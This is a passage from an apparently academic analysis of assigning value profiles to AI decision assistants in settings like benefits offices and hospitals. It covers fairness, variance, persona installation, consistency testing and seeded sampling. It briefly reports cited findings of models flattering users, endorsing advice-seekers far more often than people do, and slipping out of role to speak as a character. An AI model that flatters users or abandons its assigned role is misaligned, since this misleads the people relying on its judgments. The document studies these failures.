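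Fitting a profile to each user also makes the overall spread of advice reflect the patients who use the assistant rather than the physicians it replaces. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as steerable pluralism because the model follows one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani add that predicting individual preferences accurately doesn't show that a system covers the views of a wider population.

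Neither a fitted nor a random profile works well for someone applying for a benefit. Using a fitted profile would mean judging applicants by their own values, and anyone who misses deadlines would presumably prefer a profile that forgives lateness. Assigning each person a random profile concentrates bad luck on the same people. Suppose a person sends in ten late documents over the years, and a randomly drawn profile has a 60 percent chance of being one that accepts late documents. If the office draws a new profile each time, the chance of ten refusals is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01 percent. If it draws one profile for life, the chance is 40 percent. A person who draws a strict profile gets the same result as under an algorithmic monoculture, even though the population of profiles is diverse.

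### How well can a profile fit a person?

Chandak and colleagues regard steering a model towards a patient's values as an open question and cite evidence that it works only to a limited extent. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested several methods of steering models towards a person's values in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They used a questionnaire in which 959 Americans rated how similar they were to the people in 57 short descriptions. The answers give each person a score on 19 values, including achievement, power and tolerance. The person's average is then subtracted from each score, so the values they rate above their own average have positive scores.

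A language model rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this rating by the person's score for that value and picks the two values with the highest products. Suppose someone with scores of 1.0 for tolerance and 0.7 for achievement asks about a promotion. If the model rates the relevance of tolerance as 0.5 and of achievement as 1, the products are 0.5 and 0.7, so achievement comes first even though the person generally cares more about tolerance. The model is also instructed to give less weight to relevant values that the person ranks below their own average.

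Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried this on 152 of the profiles, chosen to be as different as possible, using dilemmas in which values conflict. Another model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The table shows how closely the ranking of values in the answers matched the user's own ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| What the model had to work with | Rank correlation |
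|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 |
| Only the values relevant to the question | 0.37 |
| The relevant values, plus fine-tuning | 0.52 |

Demographic details added almost nothing. A designer who fits profiles by age or ethnicity would therefore treat people differently because of their group without matching their values noticeably better. These results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, tested without fine-tuning, showed the same pattern, with 0.07 for demographics and 0.35 for the relevant values.

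Even the better results may make little difference to readers. When 51 people rated answers on a scale from 1 to 6, the values that the instructions targeted scored 4.62, compared with 4.44 in answers without personalisation. This test used only instructions, so fine-tuning might have made a more visible difference. The match was poorest for people who put power, status or achievement first, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh tentatively attribute to the model's default tendency towards caring and cautious answers.

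A profile that fits well creates other risks. Poole and Jahanbakhsh want answers that express a user's priorities, even if the user disagrees with them. A system that infers the profile from which answers the user liked can easily confuse priorities with agreement, and may end up flattering the user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice in line with a person's values is likely to be more persuasive to that person, so someone could use the profile to manipulate them. They call for informed consent that users can withdraw, and for telling users when a system has tailored its content.

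Halpern and colleagues worry that extreme personalisation creates echo chambers, so they keep the set of profiles small. A user can then get the closest profile in the set instead of one built for them. In film and book experiments by Matz and colleagues, agents narrowed people's choices more when picking items one at a time than when picking a whole set together. This suggests another reason for caution, since medical decisions usually come one at a time. An assistant that keeps recommending what is most typical of a patient could miss when the patient wants something else.

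An assistant could explain both options and leave the decision to the patient. Current models generally do the first but not the second. In the written answers that Chandak and colleagues analysed, models mentioned on average 86 percent of the values in play, counting both sides equally. But when the researchers removed the instruction to choose an option, about 99 percent of responses still recommended one.

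### Users who decide about others

If a profile belongs to a caseworker, the caseworker gets consistent advice, but the neighbours get different answers if their applications go to caseworkers whose decisions differ, as in an office without AI. The caseworker signs the decision and can explain it, so applicants can hold a person accountable. The employer shares the responsibility because it supplied the assistant.

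An assistant with a profile fitted to the caseworker mostly recommends what the caseworker would have done anyway. This preserves the variation among caseworkers, but also any prejudice in the past decisions used for fitting. A caseworker who was unsure may mistake the assistant's agreement for independent support.

An assistant with a randomly drawn profile sometimes disagrees with the caseworker, which gives them something like a second opinion. Random profiles also keep the office's overall approval rate steady. Suppose 60 of 100 caseworkers would approve the late application, and each follows the assistant half the time when the two disagree. If every assistant favours approval, 20 of the 40 refusers switch, and approvals rise to 80. If profiles are drawn at random so that 60% favour approval, 24 of the 60 approvers get an assistant that favours refusal, and 12 of them switch. But 24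 of the 40 refusers get an assistant that favours approval, and 12 of them switch too, so approvals stay at 60 on average. This holds however often caseworkers defer.

### Operators

If the profile belongs to the operator, a benefits office has one policy on late documents, much as an employer has its own hiring standards. Neighbours with the same case get the same answer if they apply to the same office. Answers vary between operators, so one town may refuse a late form that the next town would accept. A job applicant can try another employer, but someone who needs a benefit may have to move house to apply to a different office.

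Operators are probably the easiest of the four to hold accountable. An organisation has managers and a legal identity, and it can publish its priorities before anyone applies. If it is a public body, voters can object to those priorities.

But operators have their own interests. Chandak and colleagues cite research that found physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment were the strongest predictor of regional differences in healthcare spending, ahead of patients' preferences and financial incentives. A hospital or insurer could therefore save money by choosing a profile that favours watchful waiting over intervention. Patients would find it hard to tell whether the choice reflected a sincere view of medicine or a wish to save money, which is a reason to limit who can pick a profile.

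### Instances

If each instance has its own profile, an office is like a court whose judges disagree. Two neighbours with similar cases may get different answers from it on the same day. Each instance's consistency mainly helps auditors, who can compare hundreds of its decisions, because applicants benefit only if they return to the same instance.

An instance can produce reasons for a decision, but dismissing it punishes nobody, whereas a judge can defend a ruling in person and lose the job over a bad one. The office that runs the instances therefore has to answer for each decision and for choosing to run instances that disagree.

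Instances are also easy to copy, so starting more of them can change the mix of profiles. Suppose an office with 60 need-first and 40 deadline-first instances starts 20 more, all deadline-first. The mix is now 60 to 60, although nobody's opinion has changed. Wu and Bodhwani describe the general problem that splitting one perspective into two gives it more influence when every component of a system has equal weight. The office should therefore fix the share of cases that each profile handles, whatever the number of copies.

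A large population of instances can share one language model. *CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) simulates crowds for tasks such as voting and product ratings. The shared language model produces a reference decision, and a second generative model adds a bias that depends on each simulated person's profile. A benefits office could use a similar design, though all its instances would share the model's factual mistakes. The profiles in *CrowdLLM* can include demographic characteristics, which would be a poor basis for decisions about benefits.

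### Cases

A profile can also last for only one case. The office draws it when an application arrives, uses it for every question the application raises, and then discards it. If an application involves both a late document and a disputed estimate of income, the same priorities settle both questions. Drawing a new profile for each question could put need first on one and strict enforcement first on the other. This consistency is most useful in long cases, such as a hospital stay that requires dozens of decisions about one patient.

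If the office computes the draw from the identity of the case, a person who resubmits the same case can get the same answer. Whether the neighbours get the same answer depends on whether the office counts their applications as one case or two. Either way, nobody holds a lasting view on late documents that a critic could challenge, so the office can defend only its target distribution and the fairness of its draw.

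| Profile belongs to | Who gets consistency | Who bears the variation | Who is answerable | Two identical applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected user | That user, across all their cases | Different users | The operator, and the user if they chose the profile | May differ every time they apply |
| Caseworker | The caseworker | Applicants to different caseworkers | The caseworker and the employer | May differ within one office |
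| Operator | Everyone who applies to that operator | Applicants to different operators | The operator | Same answer from one operator |
| Instance | Anyone who returns to that instance, and auditors | Applicants to the same office | The operator, for the whole mix | May differ within one office |
| Case | Anyone who resubmits that case | Applicants with different cases | The operator, for the draw | Same answer only if they count as one case |

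### How unit size affects the match

The number and size of the units determine how closely a population of randomly drawn profiles matches its target. Suppose unit i handles a share wᵢ of the cases, and the shares add up to 1. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the unit's profile approves a certain application and 0 if it refuses. If the designer draws the profiles independently from a target distribution in which a share p approve, each Xᵢ has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The overall approval share is

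S = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

The mean of S is p, so the match is right on average. Multiplying a quantity by wᵢ multiplies its variance by wᵢ², and the variances of independent quantities add up, so

variance of S = p(1 − p) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

With p = 0.6 and 100 equal units, the sum of squares is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. The variance is 0.0024, and the standard deviation is about 0.05. The office will usually approve between 50 and 70 percent of such applications.

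Suppose one unit handles half of the cases and fifty others handle 1 percent each. The sum of squares is 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255, and the standard deviation is about 0.25. The match is therefore about as unreliable with these 51 profiles as with four equal units. If the large unit approves, the overall share is about 80 percent, and if it refuses, about 30 percent. The average over many draws is still 60 percent, but a single draw almost never gives a share close to that.

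This matters most for operators, because a few large organisations may handle most cases. Economists use the same sum of squared shares, called the Herfindahl index, to measure market concentration. When profiles belong to users or cases, each share is usually tiny. Ten thousand cases with their own draws give a standard deviation of only 0.005. But if identical applications share a draw, a hundred copies count as one unit and all get the same answer.

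The sum of squares also measures how often identical applicants get equal treatment. With a large number of applicants, it is the chance that two of them, picked at random, have their cases decided by the same unit. They get different answers only if they have different units and those units disagree, which has a probability of

2p(1 − p) × (1 − sum of wᵢ²)

This is 48 percent with 100 equal units and 36 percent with one dominant unit. When profiles are independent, larger units treat more identical applicants alike and match the human split less reliably.

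Real operators may not have independent profiles. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that standard deployment rewards a single coherent pattern of responses unless institutions commit to preserving pluralism. Many operators might simply keep a developer's default settings. If the decisions of any two units have a correlation of r, the sum of squares in the variance formula becomes

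sum of wᵢ² + r × (1 − sum of wᵢ²)

With 100 equal units, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.22, so having many operators does not guarantee a good match.

### Assigning profiles by quota

A designer can reduce chance deviations by filling quotas instead of drawing each profile independently. For 100 equal instances, the designer could randomly assign 60 need-first profiles and 40 deadline-first profiles, one to each instance. Every instance still has a 60 percent chance of getting a need-first profile, but the total is always exactly 60. When the office retires an instance, its replacement takes over its profile.

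When units handle different numbers of cases, the quota has to count cases rather than units. If the designer gives the need-first profile to 31 of the 51 units in the earlier example, picked at random, the standard deviation of the approval share is still about 0.24, because the share depends almost entirely on which profile the large unit gets. An exact match requires the large unit and ten small ones to put need first, which covers 50 plus 10 percent of cases. If the large unit puts the deadline first, the overall approval share can't exceed 50 percent even if all the small units approve. The large unit therefore has to follow the majority's priority, so half of all applicants have no chance of being judged by the minority's.

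A quota for one conflict also leaves the split on other conflicts partly to chance. Suppose 80 percent of need-first profiles and 20 percent of deadline-first profiles would approve an applicant with a gap in their income records, for an overall rate of 56 percent. Across 100 equal instances, the standard deviation of that rate is about 5 percentage points with independent draws and 4 with a quota on the first conflict alone. To control both conflicts, the designer needs separate quotas for the four combinations of answers. Six such conflicts would produce 64 combinations, too many for 100 instances to represent in the right proportions.

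Another option is to draw many complete sets of profiles, test each set on a varied sample of cases and keep the one that matches best. Halpern and colleagues use the same idea to prove that a small set is enough. Independently drawn sets of k equally weighted profiles have an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so at least one set must meet that bound. Therefore, 25 profiles are enough to keep the typical gap to ten percentage points.

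### Mixed designs

An operator that handles half of all cases can still match the human split if it runs several profiles. In a mixed design, each operator publishes a range of acceptable priorities, and each of its instances has a fixed profile within that range. The operator is accountable for the range, and each decision comes with the reasons of one instance.

The width of the range determines how much of the variation occurs within an office. Suppose ten offices of equal size, each a separate operator, run ten instances apiece. In five offices, eight instances would approve a late application, and in the other five, four would, so the overall approval rate is 60 percent. If each office assigns cases at random, two identical applicants to the same office get different answers 32 percent of the time in the more lenient offices and 48 percent in the stricter ones, or 40 percent on average.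 The average would rise to 48 percent if every office had the same 60–40 split, and fall to zero if each office had only one profile.

The narrower ranges therefore make treatment within an office somewhat more equal, but an applicant's chance is now 80 percent in some towns and 40 percent in others. That difference could be defensible if the towns' voters chose different priorities. If it came from a random draw, applicants in the stricter towns would have good reason to complain.

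An operator also has to describe its range in terms people can check. Numerical weights aren't enough, because changing a weight can reverse one decision, as in the involuntary hold example, without affecting others. It would be more informative to list example cases with the proportion of the office's instances that approve each one.

An operator can also limit the profiles available for fitting to users. A hospital could approve five profiles and let each patient's assistant use the one closest to that patient's values. Patients with unusual but reasonable priorities would get a poorer fit, but the hospital would remain answerable for every profile in use. This wouldn't suit the benefits office, because applicants would still have an incentive to seek the most lenient profile on the list.

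## Can a deployed model be given a fixed persona and keep to it?

An office that wants 60 need-first instances and 40 deadline-first ones has to make them from a model that already has its own priorities. Developers can change those priorities in several ways, most of which work to some degree. But in the most direct test so far, personas copied from real people varied less than the people did. Also, an instance that always gives the same answer to one case can contradict that answer in the next case.

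### From a target to a working instance

The design has six steps:

1. Choose the target distribution, after removing differences that come from mistakes or prejudice.
2. Draw the profiles. The designer can copy the priorities of a sample of real officers, which keeps together priorities that tend to occur in the same person, or estimate a distribution of weights and draw from that.
3. Install each profile through written instructions, examples of past decisions, fine-tuning or steering. Steering means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
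4. Test each instance on cases that played no part in installing its profile.
5. Freeze everything that affects the answers, including the instructions, the model version and the settings that control randomness.
6. Renew the profile when the model version changes, by installing it again and repeating the tests.

### Written personas

Written instructions are the easiest method to apply. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they create variety by asking 301 people and 16 language models to name things in 12 categories, such as a city, a colour or a disease. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match another player, and some had to differ from one. When any valid answer was enough, two independent copies of the same model gave the same answer 58 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for two people.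 When the task was to differ, the copies still gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

The researchers then gave 14 of the models personas based on the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants. These personas brought the models closer to people, but people were still significantly better at giving different answers. For pairs of different models, personas didn't improve performance on this task.

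When Ballestero and colleagues told the models to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies agreed only 12 percent of the time. So the personas left much of the possible variety unused.

The result may not apply to a benefits office, because naming a city involves no conflict of values and officers don't try to disagree with one another. But it suggests that giving 50 decision-makers different descriptions doesn't guarantee that they will decide differently.

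In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) wrote prompts that describe a person's values instead of demographic details, one for each of the ten basic values in a standard psychological theory. For power, for example, they told the model to imagine being someone who greatly values power, status and control over others. They had seven models answer a 40-item questionnaire 100 times under each prompt, then mixed the answers into simulated populations. They had to decide how to represent people without a single dominant value, who make up as much as 53 percent of the population in the human research they used.

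| Mix of prompts | Similarity to the human value structure (maximum 100) |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of all ten | 79.4 |
| Human shares, ignoring people without a dominant value | 80.9 |
| Human shares, spreading those people evenly over the ten prompts | 81.8 |
| Human shares, using the model without a value prompt for those people | 82.8 |

These are averages over the seven models. The choice of model mattered more than the mix, with individual models averaging between 74.5 and 86.7.

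The score compares how values correlate across a population, such as whether people who care about tradition also tend to care about conformity. Correlations stay the same if everyone's answers move halfway towards the average, so a simulated population with half the human spread could get a perfect score. A high score therefore doesn't show that the population disagrees as much as people do. The best-scoring mix would also be an unusual way to staff an office, because about 53 of every 100 instances would have the same default priorities.

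In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of answers directly. For each survey question, their method chooses relevant traits, such as age, religion or education, and builds demographic groups from a country's public statistics. A model then writes several perspectives for each group and predicts how someone with each perspective would answer. The method averages the predictions within each group, then across groups.

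They tested this on 28,763 combinations of a question and a country. The predictions were 13 to 25 percent closer to people's answers than those of an earlier method that used one model for each broad community. On a subset of health and environment questions that people disagree about, they were 8 to 26 percent closer. On the full set, the distance from people's answers was still 0.27 to 0.29, where 0 is a perfect match.

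Weighting all groups equally worked slightly better than weighting each by its share of the population. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with more weight, which helps explain this. Their results are encouraging for the population as a whole, but they come from averaging many perspectives. An applicant would be judged from just one, and an accurate average doesn't show that any single perspective gives consistent or sensible decisions.

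### Caricature

A persona prompt can produce a stereotype of a group instead of a plausible member of it. It can also exaggerate one priority so much that the model ignores everything else.

Some models exaggerate even without a persona. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 289 people who chose between patients for a single kidney. Each patient was young or old, drank rarely or often, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally put age first, but could still prefer an older patient to a younger one who drank often and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the patient who drank less often.

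Suppose someone gives youth a weight of 1, light drinking 0.7 and good health 0.5. A young patient who drinks heavily and is in poor health then loses to an old patient who drinks lightly and is in good health, because 1 − 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.2. If the weight on youth is 3, the young patient always wins. The instruction "put need first" doesn't specify whether the office wants need to always win or to be outweighed in some cases, and an instance that follows it literally might approve a document that arrives three years late. A profile therefore has to state how much of one value outweighs another, preferably with examples.

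Group stereotypes are harder to notice because the overall numbers can look right. In an invented version of the late-document case, 40 of the 100 officers used to work in immigration enforcement. Eighteen of them (45 percent) would approve the application, as would 42 of the other 60 (70 percent). A designer describes 40 personas as former enforcement officers, and all of them refuse, while the other 60 all approve. The total is 60 approvals in both cases, but the personas exaggerate the difference between the groups and remove the disagreement within them. The totals may therefore not match on the next case.

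Writing several perspectives for each group, as Wu and colleagues do, should reduce the problem. Leaving out demographic details may work even better, since they barely helped in the tests by Poole and Jahanbakhsh.

### Past decisions as examples

An officer's past decisions avoid such labels and include exceptions that a short description would miss. But models may not learn much from them. Dickerson and colleagues found that a model shown a few of a person's kidney decisions failed to recover that person's preferences.

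*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for personal advice. About half of the human responses that clearly took a side endorsed what the advice-seeker had done. A small model, Qwen3-8B, endorsed it 83 percent of the time, and 84 percent when given five human responses as examples. The researchers also tried a program that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps any improvement, but it found none.

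Yehudai, Rozen and Gera compared the two approaches. The correlation between the models' and people's patterns of values and behaviour averaged 0.59 when the prompt described the value in words, and was 0.415 when the prompt contained only a completed values questionnaire. So it may be best to turn past decisions into a written description, as Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues did with people's ratings. But the film and book agents of Matz and colleagues did best when they had seen a person's earlier choices.

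### Fine-tuning and steering

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Dickerson and colleagues had data on 132 people who each made 40 choices between two kidney patients. They fine-tuned four models on each person's first 30 choices and tested them on the last ten. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58 to 77 percent. A small neural network and a decision tree, fitted only to these data, reached 77 and 78 percent.

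This doesn't show that the fine-tuned models learned 132 different profiles, because the training examples described the patients but not who was choosing. The models could learn only what people in general tend to do. If 60 of 100 officers approve an application, the most accurate prediction for an unknown officer is always "approve". A model trained like this on officers' decisions could reach the highest possible accuracy and still be the uniform model the office wanted to avoid. To install separate profiles, the designer has to train a separate version for each officer or tell the model whose decision to predict.

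When people could also choose to flip a coin, the fine-tuned models learned to use that option, but often for the wrong choices. More than 60 percent of their coin flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person did flip a coin.

The decision tree's good performance suggests another design, in which the language model reads the application and records the relevant facts, and a small fixed rule for each profile makes the decision. The rule would always give the same answer to the same facts, an auditor could read it, and it would stay the same if the model changed. But it could use only facts that someone had thought to include, and a new model might record different facts from the same application.

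Fine-tuning for a particular value is also hard to control. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer responses that took the same side as a human response to the same question. By the end of training, it ranked every training pair correctly, but it endorsed the advice-seeker on 89 percent of new questions, more often than before training.

They had more success with a method called PlurPO, in which the model imagines the other people affected by a situation and learns to prefer responses that none of them would veto. This brought endorsement down to 49 percent, close to the human level. But the result depended on when training stopped. Endorsement was 83 percent after one round, 70 percent after two, and 45 percent after three, before a final correction for another problem. A designer who installs profiles this way has to measure the values after every round.

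Steering requires access to the model's internals whenever the model runs, a drawback that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention when discussing earlier work that used steering to reduce flattery. An office that uses a model through a company's online service usually doesn't have this access.

### Does the same case get the same answer?

To test an instance for consistency, the office can submit one case to it many times. If the instance approves with probability p, the chance that two independent submissions get the same answer is

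p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement is 1 if the instance always gives the same answer, 0.82 if it approves 90 percent of the time and 0.5 if it approves half the time. The instance's score is its average agreement over many cases.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this score to check that their PlurPO models weren't answering at random. They took 250 prompts from each of four datasets and sampled ten responses to each prompt.

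| Type of prompt | Agreement on the same prompt | Agreement between different prompts | Coin tosses, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to cause harm | 0.967 | 0.924 | 0.568 |
| Requests for advice | 0.886 | 0.513 | 0.677 |
| Who was wrong in a conflict | 0.757 | 0.574 | 0.551 |
| Conflicts told by both sides | 0.775 | 0.512 | 0.551 |

The second column shows whether the answers depend on the case. For plans to cause harm, the model nearly always criticises the user, so even its answers to different prompts agree 92 percent of the time. An office instance that refused everyone would have perfect agreement in both columns. The gap between the columns equals twice the variance of p across prompts, so it is zero for an instance whose answers don't depend on the case.

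Coin tosses should agree half the time, but the table has them at 0.55 or more. The reason is that the formula, applied to the observed share of approvals, also compares each answer with itself. With ten answers this adds 0.05 for a fair coin, and more when some answers don't take a clear side and drop out of the count. If k of n answers are approvals, the office can avoid the error by counting only pairs of different answers:

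agreement = [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

Ballestero and colleagues make the same correction. It lowers the 0.757 for conflicts to about 0.73, so two submissions of the same conflict would get different verdicts about 27 percent of the time. That much agreement is probably enough to rule out random answers, which was the purpose of the test, but not enough for an instance that is supposed to have a fixed profile.

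The test cases should be contested, because clear cases raise the average agreement even when an instance is inconsistent on the hard ones. If 90 of 100 cases are so clear that every instance always answers them the same way, an instance that decides the other ten by coin toss still has an average agreement of 0.95. Each case should also be submitted many times, since an instance that approves 90 percent of the time will give ten approvals in a row about 35 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 answers will differ, the office needs about 300 identical answers.

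Making a model's word choice less random makes its answers more repeatable. Ballestero and colleagues found that agreement rose significantly at the lowest available randomness setting. But this can hide a weak preference, because an instance that leans only slightly towards approval might approve every time until a small change in wording leads it to reject.

### Coherence across cases

A profile has to make an instance's decisions consistent across different cases, not only when the same case is repeated. Suppose a need-first instance always approves the late application but always refuses an identical one that arrived two days earlier. It decides each case the same way every time, but no sensible set of priorities explains both decisions. An applicant couldn't predict its next decision, and an auditor couldn't say what its policy is.

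The pairs of posts that describe one conflict from both sides test this directly, because a coherent judge should give them opposite verdicts. Before training, the models cleared both narrators in 63 percent of pairs, on average. PlurPO reduced this to 27 percent. But the trained Qwen3-8B also blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both. If its figures are near the average, it contradicted itself on around half of the pairs, as often as coin tosses would. Its answers to each version on its own were much more repeatable than coin tosses.

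Instructing a model to follow a particular value doesn't necessarily make it keep to that value. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) studied how four models divide goods between people. Models given personas that cared about a specific kind of fairness didn't follow it consistently, although GPT-4o did better than the others. Different values can call for different divisions. In one of the paper's examples, the first person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the third item and the second person gets the first, each receives a value of 35, but the second item is left unused. If the first person gets the first and third items and the second person gets the second, the total is the highest possible, 120, but it is split 80 to 40.

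The form of the question also mattered. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently favoured equal outcomes when they picked from a list of options, but rarely produced them when they had to work out a division themselves. These are old models, and newer ones may be more consistent. An office should still test its instances in the format they will use at work, because a profile that is stable on a multiple-choice test may change in a written decision.

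An office can check an instance's coherence by using pairs of cases with a clear order. For example, an instance that approves a document ten days late should also approve an otherwise identical document five days late. The office can also estimate the instance's weights from half of the test cases and use them to predict its decisions on the other half. If the instance gives the same answers when cases are repeated but the weights predict those answers badly, it is either incoherent or responding to something the weights leave out, and the office needs to find out which.

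### Drift and new versions

A persona can also change during use. A language model bases each answer on the whole conversation, so a long series of earlier cases could influence its next decision. Ballestero and colleagues collected every answer in a separate conversation, so their results can't show this effect. An office can avoid much of this influence by starting a new conversation with the same instructions for every application. That is harder in cases like a long hospital stay, where later decisions depend on earlier ones.

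Models can slip out of their role even in a single answer. After the main PlurPO training, Qwen3-8B sometimes responded as if it were a person in the user's story, for example by describing its own hurt feelings. It did this in 27 percent of responses to plans to cause harm, and an extra round of training reduced that to 5 percent. It would be a serious failure if an officer persona started to speak as the applicant, so the tests should cover this.

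To measure drift, the office can insert the same test case early and late in a long conversation. If the instance approves it with probability p early on and q later, an early and a late answer agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting this from the average of the early and late agreement scores (the probability that two answers from the same stage agree) leaves (p − q)², which separates a change in the instance's priorities from ordinary randomness. For example, if p is 0.95 and q is 0.70, the agreement scores are 0.905 and 0.58, which average 0.7425. An early and a late answer agree with probability 0.68, so the difference is 0.0625, the square of 0.25.

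Offices can use the same calculation to compare an old model version with a new one. They will need to do this often, because they can't always keep the old version. Ballestero and colleagues tested 16 models in November 2025, but two were no longer available when they ran the persona experiment, which they published in April 2026. An office can keep an openly published model for as long as it likes, but it will then miss later improvements.

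Reusing the old instructions or training method on a new model may not restore the profile. The version of PlurPO designed for Qwen3-8B failed on Llama 3.1 8B because the people Llama simulated vetoed every response, leaving nothing to train on. The researchers had to adjust the method for each model family, but the training examples made with Qwen3-8B did work on a larger model from the same family. The office should therefore keep a record of how each instance decided a varied set of cases, and treat the instructions as just one way to reproduce those decisions.

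It also has to compare instances one by one. If ten need-first instances start refusing the late application after an update and ten deadline-first instances start approving it, the office still has a 60–40 split. But 20 of its 100 instances have reversed their policy, and an applicant who resubmits to one of them will get a different answer.

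## What happens if the draw is tied to the identity of the case?

An office can give the same answer to a resubmitted case without maintaining a hundred separate instances. In seeded sampling, it uses one model and computes the random draw from a fixed key. For the late document, this takes four steps:

1. The model reads the application x and estimates f(x), the share of the target distribution that would approve it. Here f(x) is 0.60.
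2. The office forms a key, a piece of text that identifies the case, such as the facts in the file or the applicant's identity number.
3. A keyed hash function combines this text with a secret that only the office knows, and turns them into a number u between 0 and 1. The number looks random, but the same text and secret always produce it again.
4. The office approves the application if f(x) ≥ u.

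The office grants the benefit if u is 0.37 and refuses it if u is 0.82. Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of approval is 60 percent, as with fresh sampling. But an applicant refused at 0.82 who resubmits the same form gets 0.82 again and is refused again.

Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, give the example of a spam filter. If the filter's answers are random, a spammer can get a message past it by sending hundreds of copies. Replacing the random draw with a hash of the message gives every copy the same answer.

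The office also has to keep f(x) steady. If the model's estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.58 the second time, the answer changes only if u lies between the two, which happens 2 percent of the time. Storing the first estimate removes that risk. The office needs to protect the secret too, because anyone who knew it could work out which applications would succeed, and an official who could change it could keep redrawing until a friend's application passed. If the office uses a new secret each year, it could publish the old one afterwards so that applicants can check their draws.

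### Three kinds of key

If the key is made from the file's content, identical files get the same answer. If 100 people submit identical copies of the late-document application, there is a 60 percent chance that all are approved and a 40 percent chance that none are. The distance from the human officers' 60–40 split averages 0.48, slightly worse than the 0.4 of a uniform model that always approves. The human spread appears only across different cases. If 100 different applications each have a 60 percent chance of approval, about 60 are approved.

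No rule that always gives identical files the same answer can avoid this problem. Cotter and colleagues prove that, on at least one measure of performance, such a rule must differ from the random one by at least the largest value of

Pr(x) × min{f(x), 1 − f(x)}

where Pr(x) is the share of all cases that are identical to x. If the late-document application makes up a tenth of the office's cases, the minimum is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If it makes up all of them, the minimum is 0.4. A content key therefore works best where cases are rarely exactly alike.

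The office also has to define "content". If the key is the raw text of the form, an extra space creates a new case with a new draw. Cotter and colleagues note that a spammer could defeat even a deterministic filter with variants that differ only in whitespace. An applicant who sends three such variants of a form has a 94 percent chance of at least one approval. The key should therefore contain only the facts that the rules allow the office to consider, in a standard format.

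Even then, honest new evidence changes the draw. Suppose a successful applicant adds a doctor's letter, which raises f(x) from 0.60 to 0.85. Because the file's content has changed, it gets a new u, so there is a 15 percent chance that the office refuses the stronger application after approving the weaker one.

A key made from the person's identity avoids this. An applicant with a u of 0.82 is rejected if 60 percent of officers would approve and accepted if 85 percent would, so better evidence can only help. Identical applicants now have separate draws, and the 60–40 split reappears among the 100 copies. The drawback is that an unlucky draw follows a person to every office that uses the same key and secret. Someone with a u of 0.95 loses every case at those offices that fewer than 95 percent of officers would approve.

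If the key combines the person and the operator, a person's draw at one operator is independent of their draw at another. Suppose someone applies to two lenders, with approval probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7. With a person key, both lenders refuse whenever u is above 0.7, which is 30 percent of the time. With a person-and-operator key, the chance of two refusals is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. The person key also makes two approvals more likely, at 50 percent instead of 35, and the average number of approvals is 1.2 either way.

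The two lenders could use the same model. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm doesn't have to be deterministic, and they mention an unpublished manuscript in which Creel prefers randomisation by individual firms to a mix of fixed algorithms. Keying the draw to both the person and the operator would randomise by firm while keeping each firm's answers repeatable.

Tying the draw to the identity of the case helps less when there is only one operator. Someone who draws a bad number at the only benefits office keeps it for every later application there. The office could add the event behind the application, such as the loss of a particular job, to the key that determines the draw, so that a new event brings a new draw. Adding the date would be a mistake, because anyone could then get a new draw by waiting a day.

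An office that wants neighbours with identical cases to get the same answer can instead tie the draw to the content of the case and the operator. Another office may still decide differently.

### One lottery number or one for each school

School systems have faced the same choice between shared and independent draws. In many cities, students rank schools, and the city uses a lottery when a school has too many applicants. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, describe two common methods. Under single tie-breaking, one lottery ranks the students for every school, so a student's number works like a person key. Under multiple tie-breaking, each school holds its own lottery, which is like a person-and-operator key.

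Both methods are usually part of a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each student applies to their favourite school, which provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists. A school can drop a student it has kept if someone with higher priority applies, and places become final only when there are no more rejections.

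New York City gives each student a single lottery number for high school admissions. In *Rules, Choice, and Chance*, Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026) simulated these admissions and compared students by how lucky their number was.

| Outcome in New York | Luckiest tenth | Unluckiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 71.8% | 13.3% |
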